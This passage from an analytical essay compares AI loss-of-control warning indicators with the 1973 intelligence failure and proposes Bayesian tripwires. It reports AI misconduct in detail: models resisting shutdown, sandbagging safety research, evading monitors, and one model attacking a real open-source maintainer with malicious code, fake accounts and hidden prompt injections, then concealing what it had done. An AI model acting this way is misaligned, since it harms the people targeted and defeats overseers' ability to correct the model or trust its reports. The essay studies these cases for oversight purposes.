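The researchers also estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion of additional harm, starting from a worldwide cybercrime cost of about $500 billion a year. To bring that additional harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. These figures are very uncertain. The starting point could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, many of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and the calculation ignores the help that AI gives to defenders. The proposed threshold does not depend on these figures, because it is based on the observation that models had gone from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it.

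The method did not produce a threshold for biological weapons because there is too little evidence about the later stages of an attack, such as turning an agent into a weapon and spreading it. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues would measure the normal rate of AI progress, rather than expected harm, and check whether a new model breaks the trend. They think this approach already fits the wording used by all three leading companies.

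### What governments and international bodies watch for

Governments have so far mostly relied on the companies' own thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Anterola and colleagues point out that a developer breaks this rule only by failing to follow its own framework. A company with precise thresholds may therefore run a greater legal risk than one with vague thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets such laws, covers its released models and, in some cases, internally used models that might get around oversight.

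A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy evaluate loss of control. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the bill's definition includes a system that acts contrary to instructions, works beyond its intended scope or resists shutdown. Many small incidents could qualify, and the coding assistant that deleted a database might be one of them. It would not qualify under the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review by a large international group of experts.

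The International AI Safety Report tracks both capabilities and behaviour, including whether models can tell a test from real use. Early in 2026 it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Like a national intelligence estimate, it informs governments but does not set a trigger for action. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on preparing for loss-of-control emergencies. Its non-binding proposals cover how to detect an incident, whom to alert and how to contain it, which the Institute for Security and Technology's scale leaves out.

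### Lists and tripwires compared

| Scheme | Capability or behaviour | Numbers or words | Who reads the sign | Action attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's seven indicators and scale | Behaviour | Words, with a few counts | Nobody in particular | None |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Capability, and how much people rely on the system | Mostly words; numbers for automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Published risk analysis; delay in two competitive situations |
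| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Capability | Mostly words; some numbers for AI self-improvement | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Capability | Words | The company | Safeguards, often in discretionary terms |
| Proposed common threshold for cybersecurity | Capability | Numbers | Outside testers could | Stronger safeguards, but no body to enforce them |
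| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Both | Mostly words | Scientists | None |

The institute's scheme is an indicator list. The proposed cybersecurity threshold comes closest to a pure tripwire, although no company has to obey it. OpenAI's framework is also a tripwire, but the company's leaders decide whether it has been triggered. Anthropic's policy was once similar but now works more like a regular intelligence estimate, with a few commitments to act under particular conditions.

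The schemes that specify an action for a warning sign all measure capability, while the institute's list of suspicious behaviour specifies no actions. If a model deceived its testers, that alone would not cross any threshold in the table that requires a response. The company might still act, but someone would first have to decide what the deception meant.

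## Which assumptions could explain AI warning signs away?

When a model deceives its testers, the people interpreting the deception already hold beliefs about such models. Three of these beliefs could lead them to dismiss it, as the Concept led Israeli intelligence to dismiss warnings in 1973: that misconduct in a test is only an artifact of the test, that current systems are too weak to do serious harm, and that a model with dangerous plans would reveal them in its visible reasoning. There is real evidence for each belief, but little documentation so far of people dismissing AI warning signs because of them. Much of the worry therefore rests on the analogy with military intelligence.

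### "It was only a test"

AMAN explained Egypt's troop movements as an exercise. Similarly, an AI system's misconduct can be explained away as something that happened in a test. In the clearest case so far, an AI model applied this explanation to people it was attacking.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks used to measure hacking skill. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, setting them a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6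 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then submitted the code and created several fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to approve it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. When someone questioned the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

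The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI declared a security incident and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it judged GitHub to be real but still treated the developers there as part of the test. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined how much this belief mattered. The researchers had Mythos 5 continue from the moment before it submitted the code, this time in a simulation with no internet connection. On a long task, a model works from a written summary of what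 it has done so far. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered in separate questioning by the researchers that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

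Mythos 5 had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Most commonly, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that somebody had planted the project as a target. Real programmers who use such assistants keep the same file, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, though they could not examine the training. AMAN's explanations in October 1973 favoured one conclusion just as consistently.

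#### Two readings on one scale

The scale from 0 to 5 proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues shows how much depends on whether people treat such an incident as only a test. AISI was running a test, but the targets were real, so neither the conditions for research nor those for products fit the incident neatly. Applying the published conditions both ways gives these levels:

| | As a research finding | As conduct towards a real project |
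|---|---|---|
| The July incident alone | Level 1 | Level 2, with two conditions for Level 4 |
| Together with similar incidents in other tests | Level 2 | Level 3, with the same two conditions for Level 4 |

The two conditions are strategic concealment and at least three indicators in a single case. Mythos 5 hid what it had done by editing its earlier activity. Its fake identities were deception, its pressure on the maintainer was manipulation, and the accounts it created for the attack were probably unauthorised resource acquisition. Measurable harm is another Level 4 condition, but Mythos 5 did not cause any.

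The similar incidents include four that Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude therefore had a better excuse than Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google have also attacked or broken into real systems during 2026.

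#### How far the test excuses the model

The people who investigated the July incident did not explain it away. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic treated the incident mainly as a lesson about how to evaluate AI agents safely. But in October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

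Someone who wanted to discount the incident could cite AISI's caveats. AISI saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, with the filters off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going outside the task, but other agents did the same with correct instructions. The caveats are good reasons not to guess how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers in ordinary use, but they do not show that it wouldn't.

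Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour would recur. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs. Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, did so in 8 percent, and two models never did. The researchers advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Such statements are unreliable, since OpenAI found models expressing this belief in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

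At least one case also occurred outside any test. Anthropic (2026) recounts that an autonomous agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

#### Shutdown experiments and ambiguous instructions

Another innocent explanation is that the testers gave the model confusing instructions. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and continued with the problems. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish report that this happened in up to 97 percent of runs in some versions of the test, and sometimes even when the instructions explicitly told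 the model not to interfere.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the model had conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models they tested that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models complied. Palisade's own experiments confirmed that the clarity and emphasis of the instructions made a large difference, but did not stop every model from resisting shutdown.

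This is a much better way to discount a sign than AMAN's answer that the Arabs were always apprehensive. The explanation made a prediction that could have failed but mostly came true. That result gives good reason to doubt that the models were trying to preserve themselves. It is less reassuring about accidents, because people often give agents ambiguous instructions, and an operator who needs to stop an agent may not have said in advance which order takes priority.

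### "Current systems cannot yet do serious harm"

AMAN thought Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft to strike Israel's airfields. Early in 2026 the International AI Safety Report took a somewhat similar view of AI, judging that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Many people outside the field go further and, as Tkeshelashvili (2026) complains in *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, often treat loss of control as science fiction. Someone who holds either view can accept that a model lied or resisted shutdown and still conclude that the behavior doesn't matter yet.

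The experts' judgement was careful and may still be correct, but it was based on what models could do at the time, and models can now do more. By April 2026 models had begun to finish the 32-step simulated attack that earlier ones never completed, and in September Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by the start of December two of OpenAI's Astra models had beaten the hardest hacking range AISI had ever built.

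To escape human control permanently, a system would have to keep running, hide for long periods and withstand attempts to remove it, as well as hack. Success in a hacking test is weak evidence of those other abilities. The assumption is therefore out of date about hacking, which is an important ability, and uncertain about the rest. Someone who still relies on it in December needs to know which missing ability makes the systems safe, and when anyone last tested for it.

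AISI began giving models open internet access in its hacking tests when they were much weaker, and judged the risk acceptable. In its account of the July incident, it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is the clearest documented case of a stale belief about AI capabilities contributing to an incident. It resembles AMAN's reliance on Marwan's old reports more than its treatment of the troops along the canal, because AISI had stopped checking a premise rather than dismissed a particular warning sign.

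An evaluator waiting for signs that a model could escape a sandbox would have been watching for the wrong ability. Just as Sadat found a plan that did not require the missing aircraft, the agents did not need to break out of their sandbox, because AISI had already given them internet access. AISI points out that none of them tried to break out. Mythos 5 needed only one maintainer to approve a change, and AISI says that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any reliable technical barrier, prevented success.

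A better-behaved model can still pose more risk. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as both its best aligned so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) object to the comparison because clients choose to climb, whereas people may come to depend on AI as passengers depend on an aircraft. They agree that more capable models can do more harm when they fail.

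Anthropic judged the risk of seriously harmful misaligned actions by Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". This is more useful than "low" alone because it shows that the assessed risk rose. Earlier internal versions of the model had escaped a restricted environment and then advertised the exploit on public websites. When a user asked one version to end a single job, it shut down others as well. Verma and Tkeshelashvili match these and other incidents to the seven indicators. For example, they count attempts to find credentials and gain extra permissions as unauthorised resource acquisition. They do not say what level of warning the incidents justify.

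### "We would see it in the model's reasoning"

Israel's army planned around AMAN's promise of warning. AI developers have not promised anything so absolute, but some rely heavily on visible reasoning, which a model writes before it answers or acts. A person or another AI system checks this reasoning for signs of misconduct. The newsletter Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the company's strategy against misalignment depends on being able to monitor models in this way, and that this monitoring has no good replacement yet. He also said he was deeply worried that the ability to do it was declining.

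The method deserves some trust. Järviniemi and colleagues could hardly have studied the July attack without reading Mythos 5's reasoning, in which it discussed its targets and sometimes noticed that they might be real. OpenAI's researchers also have good reason to study a model's reasoning before guessing about its motives.

An absence of alarming thoughts is reassuring only if the monitor would probably have seen them. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model is sabotaging its work, and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor would catch 90 percent of sabotage and raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. If it would catch only 20 percent, the chance falls only to about 4 percent. Someone who assumes the monitor catches 90 percent when it really catches 20 percent will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about eight. Dayan made a similar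 mistake when he was reassured by silence from listening devices that Zeira had left off.

Recent findings suggest that monitors are becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI found no other method that could fully replace visible reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra could evade its monitors when instructed to in tests. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

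OpenAI then found misconduct that did not depend on an instruction to evade monitors. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched programming tasks, Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10 percent when it was described as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but the company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

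OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts, and thought that for some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. So the case is evidence that a model can quietly do bad work that its monitors fail to catch, but not that Astra was planning anything worse. There is no sign that OpenAI's staff dismissed their suspicions because the monitors had found nothing, and the company investigated and published the problem. The danger that managers will take a lack of alerts from a monitor as proof of good conduct is still an inference from AMAN's case.

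A model's visible reasoning can also provide an innocent explanation for a warning sign. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model had written an invalid justification that made its actions look acceptable. The Israelis had a similar problem in 1973 when they listened to Egyptian soldiers who sincerely believed they were on an exercise. A monitor that reads only the justification may accept it, even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

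### The case for discounting the signs

All three assumptions would be much more dangerous if the published warning signs were strong evidence. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that many are not. Several of these researchers worked at AISI, so the criticism did not come from people who dismiss AI risk.

"Lessons from a Chimp" compares studies of AI scheming with experiments in the 1960s and 1970s that tried to teach language to apes. The researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Washoe might have named a new kind of animal, or she might have seen some water and then a bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from his teachers.

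Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. Studies often rely on a few memorable transcripts and lack proper control conditions. Some use prompts that push a model towards the behaviour, then describe the result with words such as "wants" or "pretends", which imply a motive the experiment has not established. The people who run these studies also come largely from a small community in which many already expect advanced AI to be dangerous, so they too can read ambiguous evidence to fit that expectation.

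These objections are strong and apply to some of the cases in the indicator literature. A model told to pursue a goal at all costs may appear to be scheming when it is only following the prompt. The shutdown experiments show how much a change in wording can change the result. A policymaker who treated every such headline as a clear warning would have been wrong about some of them.

Several of the objections do not apply to the July incident, because AISI had not asked for deception, the targets were real, and the follow-up study varied the evidence and compared several models. Others still apply. Much of the analysis relies on what models wrote about themselves, and "motivated reasoning" is a human term for a pattern whose cause nobody has established. But a reader can reject the term and still accept that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts. Summerfield and colleagues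 give good reason to discount claims about a model's intentions, but their objections are much weaker against records of its actions.

### When every result confirms the danger

The opposite assumption is that advanced models are dangerous and clever enough to hide it. Someone who assumes this will treat misconduct as proof of danger and good conduct as proof that the model is hiding something. KGB officers worked roughly this way when Moscow had them search for signs of a nuclear attack.

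UK AISI's test results are informative because they could have come out either way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined four models and found no confirmed sabotage. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it did not start sabotage on its own either. But when the researchers gave it a task in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of earlier models and often disguised what it was doing.

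A test that finds no problem is weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested. Anthropic reported that in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 behaved far better but were also much better at recognising an alignment test. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

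Bayes' rule limits how far this argument can go. If a model recognises a test, a clean result may be almost no evidence of safety, but it cannot be evidence of danger. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 60 percent of the tests it does not recognise and 5 percent of the tests it does, while a safe model misbehaves in 2 percent of both. An evaluator who starts with a 20 percent belief that the model is dangerous should lower it to about 9 percent after a clean result on a test the model did not recognise, and to about 19.5 percent if the model did recognise the test.

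Verma and Tkeshelashvili list awareness of testing among the signs of scheming and deception, but by itself it is weak evidence for either, because a capable and honest model would also notice that it was in a test. They also cite stronger evidence from a training episode in which Mythos Preview worked out how to hide its actions from the grader and left this out of its written reasoning.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how easily both sides can use the same doubt. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, against 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in OpenAI's own test of whether a model would exceed its authorised target on a hard or impossible task, Astra did so in 0 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 percent.

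An optimist could dismiss AISI's result because Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it may have thought nobody could come to harm. A pessimist could dismiss OpenAI's result because Astra often recognises tests and may have behaved well for that reason. Both points are reasonable, but anyone who discounts one result because of test awareness should also ask whether it affected the other. Neither result alone can show whether Astra is safer than its predecessor.

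### Signs that led to action

Organisations have acted on several AI warning signs, which is a reason not to simply equate them with AMAN. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against its use in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out and treated the uncertainty as a reason for precaution. However, that case concerned misuse by people, and Anthropic did not have to decide whether the model itself was misaligned.

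After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. It tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reconsidered how it designed the evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic searched for more incidents. It had found three in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, but had missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. It found a fourth incident in that set, from January, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

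OpenAI took a more disruptive step after a research model gained limited internet access. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, as it later described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It afterwards ran its frontier training without live internet access, though it could have called the episode a minor fault in a test environment because the model's access was limited.

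In the AISI and OpenAI cases, the first sign was a concrete event on a network, which left little room to argue about what a model had meant. The organisations also controlled the systems and could stop them for days or weeks without anyone else's consent. A gradual decline in the quality of a model's work, or suspicious reasoning in a test, would probably be easier to explain away. The public record cannot show how often that happens, because an organisation that decides a sign was harmless has little reason to publish it.

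## How could AI indicators be written so that they are harder to explain away?

AI developers can face the same situation in which AMAN went wrong. They see evidence that fits both a harmful and a harmless explanation, they already believe the harmless one, and acting on the harmful one would be expensive. A developer can make this mistake less likely by deciding, before the evidence appears, which harmless explanations it will accept and how it will test them. AI differs from attack warning in other ways, which also affect how to write an indicator.

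### Where the comparison fails

American analysts learned what Soviet mobilisation looked like from the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but there is no past case of catastrophic loss of control of AI to learn from. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear consensus even on which warning signs are best. Any likelihood ratio linking a sign to catastrophe would therefore be a guess. But developers run their models on enormous numbers of tasks and can count how often a model hides a mistake, so an indicator of that model's tendency to hide mistakes is much easier to calibrate than an indicator of catastrophe. Analysts would still have to judge how much the tendency raises the risk of catastrophe.

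A well-placed spy could report Egypt's decision to attack, but loss of control over AI may not involve a decision. In *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) contrast a quick, open takeover with a gradual build-up of threats and weaknesses that leads to the same outcome. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also think a gradual loss is more likely, and warn that by Level 4 on their scale the systems may already be in wide use. When change is slow, each month looks much like the last, as it did with Soviet ships in the Mediterranean. Reviewers should therefore compare new results with a fixed early baseline as well as with last month's results.

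AMAN had its reputation to protect, but it did not create or profit from the Egyptian army it was assessing. An AI developer earns money from the model it is judging and holds most of the evidence. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer can also retrain the model until the warning sign disappears, even if the danger remains.

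But a developer can run the same situation again. AMAN could not replay the first week of October without the announced exercise to see whether the guns still moved to the canal. Järviniemi and colleagues could replay the July attack with Mythos 5 and other models. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. This result makes it much harder to excuse an attack by saying that the model did not know better.

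### One indicator in full

The example below is for a company that tests an AI agent on software tasks before release. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The model conceals a harmful action from its operators |
| Observation that counts | Records the model cannot edit show that it did damage beyond its authority, then deleted, altered or misreported the evidence |
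| Harmless explanations allowed | Its instructions led it to remove the evidence; its summary of earlier work had lost the facts; it had reason to think nothing real was at stake |
| Follow-up test | Within seven days, staff restart the model 20 times from just before the concealment, in an isolated copy. They tell it to report every action, restore its full history, and give it strong evidence that the people and data are real |
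| Likelihood ratios | 8 for at least one confirmed case in 1,000 tasks; 0.125, 1.8 or 20 for the follow-up, depending on the result |
| Assumption it bears on | "This model tells its operators what it has done", held with 98 percent confidence |
| Review of the assumption | Every 90 days, and immediately after a confirmed case, a new version of the model, or new access such as the internet |
| Who reads the result | A team with no part in training or selling the model, and an outside evaluator with the same records. Each writes down an estimate before seeing the other's, and the higher one applies |
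| Action | At 5 percent, a person must approve every irreversible step. At 50 percent, the model stops working on its own and the company delays its release |

The observation depends on outside records because a model's visible reasoning is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening faster than they had expected.

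A model that hides something only because a tester told it to has shown a capability. The assumption is about propensity, or what the model tends to do unprompted, and *Lessons from a Chimp* treats capability and propensity as separate questions. The paper also criticises the ape-language researchers for never stating a null hypothesis, the mundane explanation that their results would have to rule out. The third row of the table gives a null hypothesis for each case.

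*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for AI scheming in public posts, already uses rules of this kind. A confident false statement by an AI scores zero unless there is evidence that it was strategic. Behaviour that the user engineered also scores zero unless the AI went beyond what the prompt set up. Each innocent explanation is thus paired with the evidence that would rule it out. But unlike a developer, someone scoring a post usually cannot rerun the event.

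Staff who think of a harmless explanation that is not on the list should be free to propose and test it, but the restrictions stay in place until they have the result. The company should also state in advance what would end a restriction. AISI did so after the July incident, when it published three changes it would make before resuming its riskiest tests.

### Where the numbers come from

Suppose the team thinks that a model with a tendency to conceal would produce at least one confirmed case in 1,000 tasks 80 percent of the time, and a model without it 10 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 8. With a prior of 2 percent, a confirmed case raises the odds of a tendency to conceal from 1 to 49 to 8 to 49, a probability of about 14 percent. The team also fixes these estimates for the follow-up:

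| Restarts in which the model conceals again | Chance if it tends to conceal | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 2% |
| 1 to 4 | 30% | 17% | 1.8 | 22% |
| 5 or more | 60% | 3% | 20 | 77% |

The team counts the 20 restarts as one result because they all begin from the same episode. The action levels come from the earlier rule about when to act. Requiring human approval is worthwhile at 5 percent if it would avoid a loss 20 times as large as the loss it causes. Stopping the model causes a much greater loss, and is worthwhile at 50 percent if it would avoid a further loss twice as large as the one it causes.

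Some people who study AI risk have already tried to fix their reactions in advance. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated about a 25 percent chance that the first AI systems able to replace top human experts would be scheming, and described in numbers how he expected to change his mind. The forum post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* instead relies on a remembered expectation. It reports no traces of scheming in models' written reasoning during ordinary training, and presents this as reassuring because in 2022 the author might have expected some from such capable models. This is reasonable, but an estimate written down in 2022 would have been less open to hindsight bias.

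The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that someone who reasons by Bayes' rule and now thinks catastrophe unlikely should not be able to predict that the next model will make them more worried. A team can use this point to check its written ratios. In the example, the three follow-up results have chances of about 70, 19 and 11 percent, and the revised probabilities, weighted by those chances, average 14 percent, the same as before the test. If team members privately expect their probability after the follow-up to average more than 14 percent, their written ratios don't express what they believe.

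### An invented result

In one of the 1,000 tasks, the model deletes a customer's only backup to free disk space, then edits the log to make it look as if the backup never existed. A second copy of the log, which the model cannot access, records both the deletion and the edit. The model's instructions included keeping the log tidy.

That is a good harmless explanation, and ordinarily an engineer could accept it and stop investigating. But the probability has reached 14 percent, so a person must approve every irreversible step even before anyone knows why the model edited the log.

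Staff then restart the model. With nothing changed, it hides the deletion in 15 of 20 restarts. To look for the cause, they also try each change separately. The model hides the deletion in 8 of 20 restarts with a clear order to report every action, in 14 with the full history, and in 13 with evidence that the customer is real. With all three changes, it still hides the deletion in 6 of 20.

The engineer was partly right, since the vague instruction accounts for much of the behaviour. But the model also conceals the deletion when none of the allowed explanations applies. The estimate uses only the result with all three changes, and its ratio of 20 takes the odds to 160 to 49, or 77 percent. The company stops letting the model work on its own. It must also review every other decision that relied on the belief that the model tells its operators what it has done, because confidence in that belief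 has fallen from 98 to 23 percent.

The scheme must also be able to reassure people, or it would repeat the mistake of RYAN. If the model had concealed nothing in the 20 restarts, the probability would have returned to 2 percent and the restriction would have ended within a week. If all 1,000 tasks had passed without a confirmed case, the probability would have fallen to about 0.5 percent.

### Frequent false alarms

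If the company applied this indicator to 100 models, two of which tended to conceal, it could expect about ten alarms from the 98 honest models and one or two from the concealing ones. Six alarms in seven would be false. Most of these would lead to a week of human approval, which a company can tolerate repeatedly. After the follow-up, the company would stop about ten concealing models for every three honest ones. Of the 100 models, another one or two honest ones would stay under human approval until further tests cleared them.

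Software can do much of the sorting. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed those, which were too many for any human team to read. But a Claude model was judging other Claude models, so it may accept the same bad excuses that they do.

### Training away the sign

Training a model on the indicator's own test scenarios may teach it to pass them without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose such training cut the chance of flagging a concealing model from 80 percent to 10 percent, the same as the chance of flagging an honest one. A clean set of 1,000 tasks would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would not be evidence that the model is honest. The developer should keep the test scenarios out of training, have outsiders write new ones, and estimate the ratios again after any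 training aimed at the behaviour.

Identical scores can also have different causes. In the simulated hacking challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, neither Anthropic's Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's restraint is less reassuring, because it might attack once those obstacles are gone. Reviewers should therefore record whether a model attacked and, if it didn't, why not, as far as they can tell.

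### Models that recognise tests

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether Anthropic's newer models behave better because they are better trained or because they are more aware of being tested. Which explanation is right matters to anyone deciding whether to trust those models with real work.

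*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2 scored high for evaluation awareness, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. A high score is supposed to mean that the awareness shaped a concrete choice. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the results for it.

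The indicator therefore needs separate ratios for tests that the model recognises. Suppose that in a recognised follow-up test, a concealing model would behave perfectly 76 percent of the time and an honest one 80 percent. A perfect result then lowers the probability of concealment only from 14 to about 13 percent, so human approval continues. A model that recognised every test could never be cleared this way, and the company would be under pressure to drop the rule. Records of real work are a better basis for ending human approval, because the model has less reason to think it is being tested. The experts who advised Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also expect tests before release to be insufficient and want continuous monitoring afterwards.

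Staff cannot rely on a model to announce its suspicions. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of AISI's simulated challenges, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. (The question may have prompted some of those answers.)

### Invented precision

A ratio of 8 is an opinion, though it looks like a measurement. Anterola and colleagues want to replace the assumptions in their own cybersecurity estimates with structured expert judgements, incident data and audited measurements.

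The company can at least check whether its decision depends on the exact figure. Suppose the ratio for the confirmed case could be from 3 to 20, and the ratio for the follow-up result from 5 to 40. The confirmed case alone gives a probability between 6 and 29 percent, so human approval is justified throughout the range. Adding the follow-up result raises the range to between 23 and 94 percent. The evidence clearly supports restricting the model, but whether to stop it depends on ratios that nobody knows well.

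The prior matters even more. If it were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 50, the confirmed case would raise the probability to only 0.8 percent and trigger nothing, and the follow-up would raise it to 14 percent. Someone sure of the model's honesty could disable the scheme by writing down a very low prior. This is the best reason to have an outside evaluator set a prior independently, and to record the date and evidence behind each prior.

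Unlike intelligence services, developers can also train one small model to hide its mistakes and another to report them, run the test on both, and count how often the indicator appears in each. A model trained to hide its mistakes may behave differently from one that learned to do so by accident, but the counts would still be better evidence of how well the test works than a guess.

### Dangers that are not on the list

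Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that loss of control may happen in ways nobody has foreseen. No list can cover those, but a developer can search for dangers without starting from known kinds of misbehaviour. Barrett and colleagues adapt a method from industries where accidents kill people. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, map who controls what and what information comes back to them, and ask how control could fail at each link. If the invented company had used this method, it would probably have found before any test that the agent could edit the log its operators relied on, which is a weakness even if the model is honest.

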